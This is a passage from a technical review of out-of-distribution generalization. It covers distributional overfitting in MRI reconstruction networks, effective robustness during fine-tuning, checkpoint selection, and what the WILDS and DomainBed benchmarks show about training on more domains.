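With one camera, the model shows distributional overfitting, meaning that ID accuracy rises while accuracy in a reversed domain falls sharply. Four cameras with a typical mix of signs are enough to stop the fall. But if the cue holds at 90% of cameras, accuracy in reversed domains drops by almost 18 points while ID accuracy barely changes, and adding cameras does not help because $b$ stays near 0.8.

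Whether OOD accuracy rises or falls during training also depends on which feature the classifier learns faster. Multiplying the background feature by three does not change the final predictions, but it makes the classifier learn the background sooner. With four cameras, accuracy in a reversed domain then rises from 8% to 69% over training, so stopping early would give a worse model. We therefore expect OOD accuracy to fall when a network learns core features before cues such as the background, and to rise when it learns the cues first.

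### Distributional overfitting in MRI

An MRI scan is slow because the scanner has to take many measurements. Accelerated MRI takes only some of them, and software reconstructs the image from those. Lin and Heckel trained neural networks to reconstruct images from a quarter of the usual measurements. A domain here is a kind of scan, such as knee scans with a particular contrast setting from a particular scanner. The networks produce an image instead of a label, so the score measures how closely that image matches one made from the full set of measurements.

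In one experiment, a U-net, a common image-processing network, was trained on brain scans with one contrast setting for 60 epochs, or passes through the training data. Image quality improved at first on both brain and knee scans. After epoch 15, it got worse on knees while still improving slightly on brains. The U-net showed the same pattern on a second pair of domains, and two other types of network also showed it when trained on brains and tested on knees. One of these networks produced a blurrier knee image, with more artifacts, after 60 epochs than after 15.

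The fall does not happen with every pair of domains. Lin and Heckel mention training on knees and testing on brains as a case where it may not appear. The training schedule may also matter, because the training steps shrank steadily over the 60 epochs. A network trained on a complete 15-epoch schedule, ending with small steps, could differ from one stopped at epoch 15 of 60.

They also trained on several kinds of brain scan together using a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, and quality on knees still declined. At least in this case, mixing scans of one body part was not enough to prevent a decline on another.

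### Training on several kinds of scan

Lin and Heckel tested whether diverse training data helps on three MRI shifts: from knees to brains, from several contrast settings to another, and from weaker magnets to stronger ones. Each shift had five to seven training domains, with 2,048 images from each. They compared networks trained on all the domains with networks trained on the single domain that transferred best. This is a demanding baseline, since finding the best domain requires testing on the target. Oppelt and colleagues' mixtures of activities rarely beat a baseline like this, but Lin and Heckel's mixtures beat it on all three shifts.

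The mixtures contained five to seven times as many images as the single domain, which could explain the gain. To account for this, the experiment also included networks trained on a quarter of each training set and copies saved at different points in training. Among networks trained on the best single domain, quality on the target rose with in-distribution quality along a nearly straight line. More images or more training moved a network along this line, but networks trained on the mixtures were above it. A quarter of a mixture is about 2,600 to 3,600 images, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

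In another experiment, Lin and Heckel added domains without adding patients. They trained one network on knee scans reconstructed from a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the measurements, then tested it on scans reconstructed from a third. It scored 0.912 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best network trained on only one of the four settings scored 0.906, and a network trained on the test setting scored 0.921, so training on all four closed 40% of the gap between those two. But this is an easy kind of new domain, because the test setting lies between two of the training settings.

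Pooling did not reduce ID quality. A single network trained on knees and brains did as well on each as a network trained on that body part alone, even when the pooled training set was cut to half its size. Unlike the cameras in the two-feature model, knees and brains may not need opposite rules, and a network can easily distinguish the two.

The gains on new domains may come more from coverage than from weaker cues. For each test image, Lin and Heckel measured how similar the closest training image was. Diverse training sets contained closer matches, and closer matches were associated with better reconstructions. This supports collecting varied data, but also suggests the benefit will be small if no added domain resembles the target.

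### The broad MRI model and early stopping

The largest experiment used 13 datasets with 413,000 image slices in total. Lin and Heckel compared networks trained on this collection with networks trained on the knee or brain part of fastMRI, a standard public dataset. They tested all of them on four datasets that were not in the collection. The networks trained on the collection did better on these four datasets and about as well on fastMRI.

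The table gives results for VarNet, the strongest type of network tested. The scores, computed using another neural network, measure how different the reconstruction looks from the true image, so lower is better.

| New dataset | Better of the two fastMRI networks | Broad network | Network trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-359, side view of the brain | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
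| NYU, knees | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| M4Raw GRE, brains at low magnetic field | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 |

The broad network closed nearly 90% of the gap to a network trained on the test dataset for the first two datasets, but only 7% for the low-field scans. The biggest absolute gain was on CC-359, which was not entirely new because the training collection included the same set of brain scans viewed from two other directions. The broad network also had at least four times as much training data as either fastMRI network, so this experiment does not separate the effects of diversity and quantity.

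It also does not show that diversity prevents distributional overfitting, because Lin and Heckel separately planned to stop training early to avoid it. They had noticed that ID quality was barely improving when OOD quality fell, so they planned to stop once improvement on fastMRI knees became marginal, a rule that needs no data from new domains. They stopped the broad U-net and vision transformer at epoch 24 of a planned 40. They list the broad VarNet as trained for 40 epochs but report no OOD scores from during training, so its quality on new datasets could have peaked earlier.

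The broad networks did at least keep their out-of-distribution accuracy through long training. Twenty-four epochs on 413,000 slices, eight at a time, is about 1.2 million updates. The narrow U-net's accuracy on knees peaked after about 150,000 updates of one image each, if it trained on about 10,000 brain images, the number Lin and Heckel give for this type of scan in other experiments. This is consistent with diverse data delaying the fall in accuracy. But the broad network was also larger, used bigger batches and had far more images, and any of these could have delayed the fall.

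Later training on a single domain can undo some of the benefit of diversity. Lin and Heckel continued training the broad networks on one of the four new datasets. Quality improved on that dataset and fell on the others. A hospital that adapts a broad model to its own scanner may therefore make it better there and worse elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning and effective robustness

Continuing to train an existing model on a narrower task is called fine-tuning, and most image and language models now go through it. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested image classifiers after every epoch of this process. They were interested in *effective robustness*, which is OOD accuracy above what a model's ID accuracy would predict. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that other models typically reach at ID accuracy $x$, the effective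 robustness of model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).$$

One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a later test set made by a similar procedure. According to their fitted curve, a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should get 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and a model with 95% should get 87.8%. Suppose a model gets 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82.5% on CIFAR-10.1 halfway through fine-tuning, then 95% and 87.8% at the end. Its effective robustness falls from 3 points to zero even though its OOD accuracy rises by 5.3 points.

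Andreassen and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. Models that had first trained on a large image collection gained effective robustness early in fine-tuning, then lost it after a peak, while their ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. Models that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. On two test sets with larger shifts, some effective robustness remained at the end of fine-tuning. Because OOD accuracy kept rising, the loss of effective robustness is not distributional overfitting as defined here, and stopping at the peak would usually give lower OOD accuracy.

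The peak was higher when the initial training data were larger and more diverse. It was higher with the version of ImageNet that has about 21,000 classes than with the ordinary version, which has 1,000, and higher still with JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images. But these comparisons do not isolate diversity, because quantity matters by itself. When Andreassen and colleagues used larger random samples of JFT, which all come from the same mixture of images, the peak rose until it leveled off. Breadth may be easy to lose, since adding a stage of training on ordinary ImageNet between the 21,000-class version and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

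Andreassen and colleagues tested whether a network loses effective robustness during fine-tuning because it forgets the broader data it was trained on. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10 alone cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing in ImageNet images kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did with CIFAR-10 alone. Training on harder examples raised peak effective robustness but lowered final accuracy, and none of their other attempts preserved effective robustness at high accuracy. This is some evidence that keeping diverse data in training is not enough to preserve effective robustness, although it concerns one small network and a mild shift.

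More recent results also show that OOD accuracy need not fall much during fine-tuning. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. OOD accuracy rose, leveled off and then fell slightly, along with ID accuracy. They attribute the late decline to ordinary overfitting. But on another dataset, resistance to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) peaked at about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy kept improving.

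These results do not conflict with the earlier ones, because Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked OOD accuracy itself rather than how far it exceeded a trend. They also trained on only one style per run, so their experiment does not test the effect of adding domains.

Unlike most of these classifiers, the broad MRI networks lost actual quality on other datasets during fine-tuning. One likely reason is that they could already do the task before fine-tuning. A classifier that has to learn a new set of classes starts with low accuracy everywhere, so its OOD accuracy can rise a lot before any loss would show.

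### Choosing a checkpoint by ID accuracy

If OOD accuracy peaks before ID accuracy, the usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the best ID validation score will miss the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images where the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data.

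They took ten networks trained on the data from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network ten times, saving a checkpoint after each of ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all the networks, the checkpoints with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

Checkpoints differed by at most about two percentage points on either measure. The ten networks differed more, with accuracy at one new hospital ranging from around 80% to nearly 90%. The starting point therefore mattered more than the epoch. The experiment covers only the last layer, so it does not show how OOD accuracy changed while the rest of the network was training.

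The pattern was clearer with a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalizes them for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. In some of the plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as in the MRI experiments. Because the penalty produced part of this range, the plots do not show how a single network's accuracy changes during ordinary training.

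Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, this time training ordinary networks with common methods and testing them at every epoch. They saw a clear trade-off when classifying scientific abstracts from a later period, and in a set of bird photographs where the link between bird and background is reversed in the test data. For portraits from school yearbooks, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. For online comments, the trade-off was pronounced when they fine-tuned the whole network but minimal when they trained only the last layer. In the fifth dataset, used to predict hospital readmissions, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together.

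They argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because of how those studies selected models. When they plotted only the Camelyon17 classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks in one plot, the inverse pattern disappeared. The classifiers had nearly the same ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracy varied widely. A study that trains every model to the end, or discards models with less than the best ID accuracy, leaves out the models it would need to detect a trade-off.

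This is a good reason to save several checkpoints and test them on domains absent from the training data. It does not mean early checkpoints are generally better, because the size of the trade-off varies so much between datasets.

Teney and colleagues doubt that more data would remove the problem unless the content of the data also changes, since a larger sample of a biased distribution is still biased. They suggest training on multiple domains as one remedy but do not test it. Camelyon17's training images already come from three hospitals, so training on a few domains evidently does not rule out an inverse pattern.

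### When OOD accuracy keeps rising

Stopping when ID accuracy levels off can also be too early. In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers for up to 1,000 epochs, although ID accuracy converged within 100. In many cases OOD accuracy kept rising slowly after that. They call continuing to train after convergence "late stopping".

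The four datasets contained digits in different positions, toy vehicles and computer-generated cars seen from different angles, and household objects under different lights. Each training set included every object and every condition but only some of the combinations. For example, a classifier might be trained on images of a cup under red light and a basket under blue light, then tested on a cup under blue light. This is easier than classifying images from a new hospital or camera, because only the combination is new.

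Sakai and colleagues also varied diversity while keeping the number of training images the same. For the cars, for example, the training set always had 3,400 images, which covered 20%, 50% or 90% of the combinations of model and angle. With low diversity, OOD accuracy was roughly 20 to 70 points below ID accuracy, depending on the dataset. The difference was about 10 to 50 points with medium diversity and smaller with high diversity.

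Training for 1,000 epochs gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy than training for 100 in 9 of 12 cases (four datasets, each at three levels of diversity). The largest gain was 22 points, at the highest level of diversity.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the count. Sakai and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best OOD accuracy in a separate trial, which someone without access to the new conditions could not do. They also tuned it separately for the short and long runs, so the difference between the two is not purely the effect of 900 more epochs.

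Their explanation is that individual neurons come to respond to one kind of object regardless of angle or lighting. Across all their experiments, a score for this property correlated closely with OOD accuracy. The property explains late stopping less well, because the score rose in only 6 of the 12 cases. OOD accuracy improved in 5 of those 6 and in 4 of the other 6, but with so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

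Stopping training when ID performance levelled off kept the MRI networks from losing OOD performance, but it would have left most of these classifiers with lower OOD accuracy than they reached with more training. Under the two-feature model, one possible reason is that the classifiers may have learned shortcuts first, such as linking a certain angle to a certain car, and needed more time to learn shape. The studies do not test this explanation.

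### Do models underfit their training domains?

Some researchers think the emphasis on overfitting is misplaced. Sultan, Sil and Florian (2022), in *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?*, argue that small models often do poorly on new domains because they have not learned the training domains well enough. They trained models to find the answer to a question in a passage of text, using five datasets at a time, and tested them on six others, which included biomedical articles and school textbooks.

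The study compared ordinary training with knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The larger model's scores for each possible answer carry more information than the correct answer alone. In one version, the small model also trained on 500,000 generated questions per training dataset. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

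| Training method | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 75.0 | 53.1 |
| Distillation | 76.4 | 56.2 |
| Distillation with generated questions | 77.2 | 57.6 |

The out-of-distribution score rose about twice as much as the in-distribution score. Three methods meant to stop models from relying on domain-specific features scored only 53.5 to 53.7, and combining them with distillation did slightly worse than distillation alone. For these small models, learning from a better teacher helped more than trying to suppress domain-specific features.

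Whether underfitting was the problem is less clear. Sultan and colleagues infer it because the model scored lower on held-out in-distribution questions with ordinary training. A model can also score lower on them because it has memorized its training examples, and distillation can reduce memorization. Training error would help distinguish the two explanations, but they do not report it. The larger model may also have passed on knowledge that helps with new domains, and the generated questions added new text from Wikipedia passages.

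The result does not rule out distributional overfitting in other settings. It compares only finished models, so OOD scores could have peaked before the end of training under any of the methods. But it shows that a better ID score can come with a much better OOD score, and that deliberately undertraining a model is a poor general strategy.

*An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (2019), an earlier paper on the same group of datasets, tested whether training on several of them would reduce overfitting to any one. It found that training on six datasets improved results on datasets outside the training set, but training on six also meant training on more questions.

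### An experiment that would test prevention

None of the studies described here varies the number of real domains, holds the total amount of data fixed, and tracks OOD accuracy through training. Sakai and colleagues come closest, but they varied combinations of familiar objects and conditions, and OOD accuracy mostly rose during training at every level of diversity. Testing whether diversity prevents the fall in OOD accuracy requires a task where that fall occurs. In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, training on more tasks delayed memorization, but those tasks had no misleading cues.

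MRI would be a good choice, since quality on knee scans is already known to fall when a network trains on brain scans. Researchers could divide 10,000 images among one, two, four, eight or more kinds of scan and train the same network on each set for the same number of updates, continuing well past the point where ID quality levels off and saving checkpoints often. They would repeat each run with different random starting points and different choices of domains, so that one unusually helpful domain could not decide the result. To test whether more data alone has the same effect, they could also train on 100,000 images from a single domain.

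Subtracting the final score from the highest score exaggerates the drop in out-of-distribution accuracy, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. It would be better to pick the best checkpoint using one group of new domains and measure the drop from that checkpoint on another group.

If diversity prevents distributional overfitting, the fall in OOD accuracy after its peak should shrink toward zero as domains are added, however long training lasts. If diversity only delays overfitting, the peak should come later, but a long enough run should still show a fall. The curves might also move up without changing shape, which would mean diverse data improves OOD accuracy without affecting the overfitting. If the two-feature model is a good guide, which of these happens will depend on how consistent the cues are across domains.

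A smaller experiment would be to retrain the broad networks of Lin and Heckel for the full 40 epochs and measure their quality on the four new datasets after each epoch. This would not separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity, but a clear fall in quality would show that 13 datasets are not enough to prevent distributional overfitting.

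## What WILDS and similar benchmarks show

Most of the experiments so far used either a few real domains or a larger number of artificial ones. Benchmarks built from real sources can have hundreds or thousands of domains, which makes them useful for studying the effect of having more. But their designers made them to compare training methods on a fixed training set, so most of their evidence about the number of domains comes from side experiments.

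### How WILDS measures a gap

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2021, consists of ten datasets. In five of them, none of the test domains appear in the training data. In iWildCam, models identify animal species at new camera traps, and in Camelyon17, they determine whether tissue from a new hospital contains a tumor. In RxRx1, they use microscope images from a new batch of experiments to identify which genetic treatment a cell received. In OGB-MolPCBA, they predict the biological activity of molecules with a new structural core, or scaffold, and in GlobalWheat, they locate wheat heads in photographs from new countries.

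CivilComments tests for subpopulation shift. A toxic-comment classifier has to do well on comments about each of eight demographic groups, all of which also appear in training. The other four datasets test both whether a model works on new domains and whether it performs evenly across subpopulations. In FMoW, for example, a model identifies land use in satellite images from later years than its training images, and its score is its lowest accuracy across five world regions.

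A low score on new domains might mean only that those domains are difficult. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to find where they grow close together. To control for this, a researcher could train a second model on the test domains and evaluate both models on the same test images. Most datasets have too little labeled data from the test domains for this, so Koh and colleagues often used a compromise they call *mixed-to-test*. They replaced part of the training set with data from the test domains, kept its size about the same, and tested on the remaining test-domain data. Because iWildCam has many cameras split at random, they judged its training and test cameras to be about equally difficult and tested on new photographs from the training cameras instead.

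The choice of control can change the gap a lot. In FMoW, the mixed-to-test control scores 48.6% and the ordinary model 32.3%, a gap of 16.3 points. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* by Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) reports that the ordinary model scores 58.3% on new images from the training years. Using that score as the control would make the gap 26 points, of which roughly 10 may come from the later images being harder.

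The next table gives the ERM baseline's ID and OOD results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the seven datasets that use the same score for both. Several of the training-domain counts come from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which introduced WILDS 2.0. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

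| Dataset | Training domains | Score | ID | OOD | Gap | Share of ID score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 25% |
| FMoW | 11 years in 5 regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 34% |
| GlobalWheat | 18 imaging sessions | Detection accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 22% |
| RxRx1 | 33 batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 25% |
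| iWildCam | 243 cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 34% |
| Py150 (code completion) | Over 5,300 code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | 10% |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 44,930 scaffolds | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | 21% |

### Do datasets with more domains have smaller gaps?

Datasets with more training domains tend to have smaller gaps, but the strength of this relationship depends on how we count domains and measure the gap. The rank correlation between the number of training domains and the gap is −0.89, where −1 would mean that the gap shrinks at every step down the table. If each pairing of a year and a region in FMoW counts as a domain, the correlation is −0.71. If we use the share of the ID score lost instead of the gap in points, it is −0.43, largely because of Camelyon17. Half of that dataset's images contain tumors, so guessing scores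 50%. The model loses 25% of its ID score, but 53% of the portion above 50%. Using 53% for Camelyon17 brings the correlation back to −0.71.

Even a stable correlation would not show that adding domains shrinks the gap, because the datasets differ in task, score, severity of shift and what counts as a domain. Camelyon17 has about 91,000 images per hospital, while OGB-MolPCBA has fewer than four molecules per scaffold. Dividing a collection more finely increases the number of domains and may also make them more alike. The gap on OGB-MolPCBA could therefore be small because the shift between scaffolds is mild, not because the model trained on 44,930 scaffolds.

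The selection of datasets adds another bias. Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in performance, and they left out several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews where the drop was modest. A dataset with little or no gap could therefore not have appeared in the table, however many domains it had.

### Adding cameras and reviewers

A better test keeps the task the same and changes the training data. WILDS 2.0 makes this possible for iWildCam because it adds 819,120 photographs from 3,215 other camera traps, none of them test cameras. Sagawa and colleagues first treated these photographs as unlabeled and tried six methods that can learn from such data. One of them, Noisy Student, has a trained model label the new photographs and then trains another model on those labels. The six methods scored between 27.9 and 32.1, all below the 32.2 that ERM scored without the extra photographs.

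The extra photographs were much more useful with their true labels. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on the original data plus 710,668 labeled photographs from the extra cameras, leaving out species that were not in the original dataset. The OOD score rose from 32.2 to 44.0 and the ID score from 47.0 to 54.6, so the gap narrowed from 14.8 points to 10.6.

This is probably the largest gain from added real domains in WILDS, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of cameras, because the training set also grew from about 130,000 photographs to 840,000 and the model trained for longer. In the two-feature model, conflicting cues make ID accuracy fall as domains are added. Here it rose by almost 8 points, so the extra photographs must have helped in some other way too, perhaps by providing more examples of rare species. The unlabeled runs don't isolate the effect of the number of cameras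 either, since methods that predict the missing labels may be inaccurate on unfamiliar cameras.

The result for product reviews was much weaker. In the Amazon dataset, each reviewer is a domain, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Adding 2.9 million labeled reviews from 21,694 other reviewers raised this score only from 54.2 to 54.7. Adding about a tenth as many reviews (268,761) by the test reviewers, separate from those in the test set, raised it to 56.4.

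### Choosing more diverse domains

*Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (Leng, Tang and Bian, 2022) presents a procedure for choosing which domains a model trains on. The procedure trains a network to recognize domains, then samples domains in a way that favors dissimilar ones. The paper applies it to iWildCam together with Fish, a training method that encourages weight updates from different domains to point in the same direction.

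Fish scored 22.0 with ordinary sampling of cameras, 22.8 with diverse cameras, and 23.4 when the procedure also chose diverse batches of photographs from each camera. These gains of 0.8 and 1.4 points are comparable to the standard deviation between repeated ERM runs on iWildCam, which is 1.3 points. The score for ordinary sampling also comes from another paper. Leng and colleagues warn that choosing diverse cameras could reduce the score with other methods, because those cameras may have far fewer photographs. Some iWildCam cameras have fewer than 20 photographs, and others have more than 2,000.

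The experiments with rotated images are better controlled. The models trained on five of 61 angles between 15 and 75 degrees and were tested on images rotated by 0 or 90 degrees. Each angle had the same number of images, so the diverse and random sets of angles had equal amounts of training data. With a method called MatchDG, choosing diverse angles instead of random ones raised average accuracy from 82.0% to 84.3% on digits and from 38.6% to 39.5% on pictures of clothing. A diverse set is likely to include angles near 15 or 75 degrees, which are closest to the test angles, so part of the gain may come from that closeness.

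These runs also provide rare evidence on distributional overfitting. Leng and colleagues saw test accuracy rise and then fall while validation accuracy on the training angles kept increasing. The drop from peak to final test accuracy was smaller with diverse angles, as we would expect if diversity limits distributional overfitting. However, the evidence comes from artificial domains and a specialized training method, and the number of domains was the same throughout.

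### Augmentations that imitate new domains

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples. Changing only a domain-specific cue can imitate a new domain without new data. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*.

Camera-trap photos have two kinds of background feature. Some, such as the number of trees in view, are specific to one camera and don't help identify animals elsewhere. Habitat also varies from camera to camera, but it is useful everywhere, because it helps rule out species. For example, no African elephants live wild in Guatemalan forests. A model trained on few cameras can learn to recognize a savanna by two particular trees in one camera's view, which fails at a new camera.

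Gao and colleagues analyze this in a linear regression. Let $D$ be the number of training domains and $p$ the number of features that vary by domain. Let $\gamma^2$ be the variance of these features between domains divided by their variance within a domain, and let $\eta$ be the error that even the best model makes because its view of the habitat is noisy. With unlimited data from each training domain and $D < p$, ordinary training has an expected excess error of at least

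$$\gamma^2\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)\eta.$$

With $\gamma^2 = 10$ and $p = 505$, the values used in the simulations, the excess error is at least $9.0\,\eta$ with 50 domains and $5.0\,\eta$ with 250. More examples per domain do not lower this bound. Randomizing the useless features leaves the model 5 features to sort out instead of 505, so it needs far fewer domains. Randomizing the habitat as well leaves an excess error of $10\,\eta$, regardless of the number of domains.

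The simulations also varied the number of domains while keeping the total number of examples fixed. As domains were added, error in new domains fell slowly with ordinary training, while targeted augmentation reduced it with far fewer domains. With 5,000 examples and fewer than 1,000 domains, generic augmentation, which alters features unrelated to the domain, was clearly worse than targeted augmentation. These results favor more domains at a fixed dataset size, although the data were generated to fit the theory.

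For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. This changes the particular trees in the background but mostly preserves the habitat. The method reached an OOD macro F1 of 36.5, compared with 30.2 for ordinary training and 33.3 for the best rival method. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera gave 34.7, so keeping the habitat added almost 2 points.

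The color of the stain that pathologists use on tissue differs between hospitals. On Camelyon17, randomly varying that color during training gave 90.5% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. Some of that 15-point lead may be due to weak competing methods, because Sagawa and colleagues got 82.0% from ERM with generic augmentation.

A model trained on three hospitals can do well at a fourth if someone knows what will change and randomizes it. This supports the proposed mechanism, since randomizing weakens a domain-specific cue without adding any patients. It also suggests that the number of real domains matters less when the important differences are known in advance. Collecting more real domains helps mainly because they can also vary in ways no one thought to randomize.

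The baseline scores in the first table are well out of date. By 2023, Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned a large CLIP model with the same augmentations and reached 97.1% on Camelyon17, only 2.3 points below its ID accuracy. On iWildCam, the model scored 45.5, with a gap of 11.1 points. Even without the pasted animals, it scored 43.5, about the same as the older network trained on thousands of extra cameras. However, CLIP's pretraining raises other questions.

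### ERM and specialized methods

If training on several domains helps, an algorithm that uses each example's domain label might benefit more than one that doesn't. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this idea with DomainBed, whose first release, in 2020, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Each algorithm had the same network and augmentation, and 20 random choices of training settings per test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, training a total of 45,900 networks.

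ERM averaged 67.0%, and the other eight algorithms averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. ERM also outperformed previously published results on four standard datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against an earlier 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that these gains came from a larger network (most earlier work on PACS used a smaller one), strong augmentation and careful tuning. They note that some competing methods might also improve with similar techniques.

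The result shows that using the domain labels added little once the data were pooled. It is little evidence about whether more domains help, because every algorithm trained on the same domains.

A shortage of domains can't be the whole explanation for the weak results of specialized methods, though Wang, Wu and Zhang argued that DomainBed's datasets have too few. On WILDS, Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three such methods: IRM; CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the network's internal features; and Group DRO, which concentrates on the training domain with the highest loss. On OGB-MolPCBA, which has 44,930 training domains, ERM scored 27.2 and the other three scored between 15.6 and 22.4. On iWildCam, CORAL was slightly ahead of ERM, at 32.8 against 31.0, while IRM scored only 15.1. Specialized methods clearly won only on CivilComments, where Group DRO raised worst-group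 accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) from 56.0% to 70.0%. The problem in that dataset was underrepresented groups, not new domains.

Since then, better training recipes have outperformed plain ERM. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), ensembles and weight averaging both beat it on DomainBed. These approaches combine many trained models, 18 in that paper's experiments, by averaging either their predictions or their weights. They require more computation to train but no domain labels for the averaging. A 2026 review, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, describes a similar lesson from ERM++, an improved version of ERM. Better initialization and optimization strengthened the baseline considerably, and the ranking of methods depended on the whole training procedure.

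Claims that specialized methods beat ERM are still common, but the size of the advantage depends on the baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS averages of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 85.5% for Fishr and 87.3% for GMoE, the best method. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.7% from ERM in 2020, slightly more than Fishr's score. GMoE changes the network itself by using a mixture of experts, so its lead may not come from how it treats domains.

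*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets when the pretrained network stays frozen. When the whole network was fine-tuned and tested on PACS photographs, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest PACS style, which leaves little room for improvement, but the result shows that gains with frozen features may not carry over to ordinary training.

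Results also depend on how researchers select models. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that several methods beat ERM when researchers select models using validation data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this kind of selection for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, because a user facing a new domain has no such data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes much of the progress reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

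As of 2026, methods that use domain labels have not shown a dependable advantage over equally well-trained ERM, so the narrow form of the DomainBed result still looks sound. The broader claim that nothing beats plain ERM is no longer true.

### Noise, few test domains and tangled labels

These benchmarks are often too imprecise to show what adding domains does. Camelyon17 is an extreme case. In the original WILDS results, its OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. With that much variation, it would take about 26 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 5% significance level. More runs would still not show how a model does at hospitals in general, because the OOD test set comes from a single hospital.

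iWildCam has 48 test cameras, which is much better, but another 32 cameras serve for validation, and success on those is a poor guide to success on the test cameras. Irie and colleagues found this by choosing checkpoints from the same training runs in two ways. Choosing by validation accuracy gave 66.6% on the validation cameras, and choosing by validation macro F1 gave 64.1%. On the test cameras, the order was reversed, at 68.6% and 69.0%. A difference of 2.5 points had disappeared.

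Small changes to training can also shift accuracy as much as the effects that researchers want to study. When Irie and colleagues reduced the batch size on FMoW from 64 to 20, worst-region accuracy rose from 31.4% to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent checkpoints brought it to 34.8%, about the same as the 34.6% reported for Fish.

The most important finding for experiments on the number of domains is that each iWildCam camera records only a small share of the species. The dataset has 182 species, but half of its cameras recorded fewer than five, and none recorded more than 24. Training therefore strongly rewards recognizing the camera, because doing so rules out most species. A small set of cameras also lacks many species altogether, and a model can't learn to name a species without examples of it. Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones, so adding cameras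 could raise the score by supplying missing species, even if it did nothing to reduce the model's reliance on background cues.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a different conclusion from Koh and colleagues about how to choose models. In DomainBed, choosing models using validation data from the training domains worked better than using whole domains withheld from training. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% with the first method and 63.8% with the second, though about 2.5 points of that difference come from ColoredMNIST alone. On WILDS, validation on new domains worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest this may be because WILDS has more domains and they differ less from one another than cartoons do from photographs.

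### Linear trends and what they can hide

*Accuracy on the Line* found close linear trends between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance on FMoW and iWildCam. It found a weaker relation on Camelyon17, where other experiments found that OOD performance fell as ID performance rose. The trends held across training sets of different sizes. If training on more domains raises ID performance, we should therefore expect OOD performance to rise too, whether or not the model relies less on domain-specific cues.

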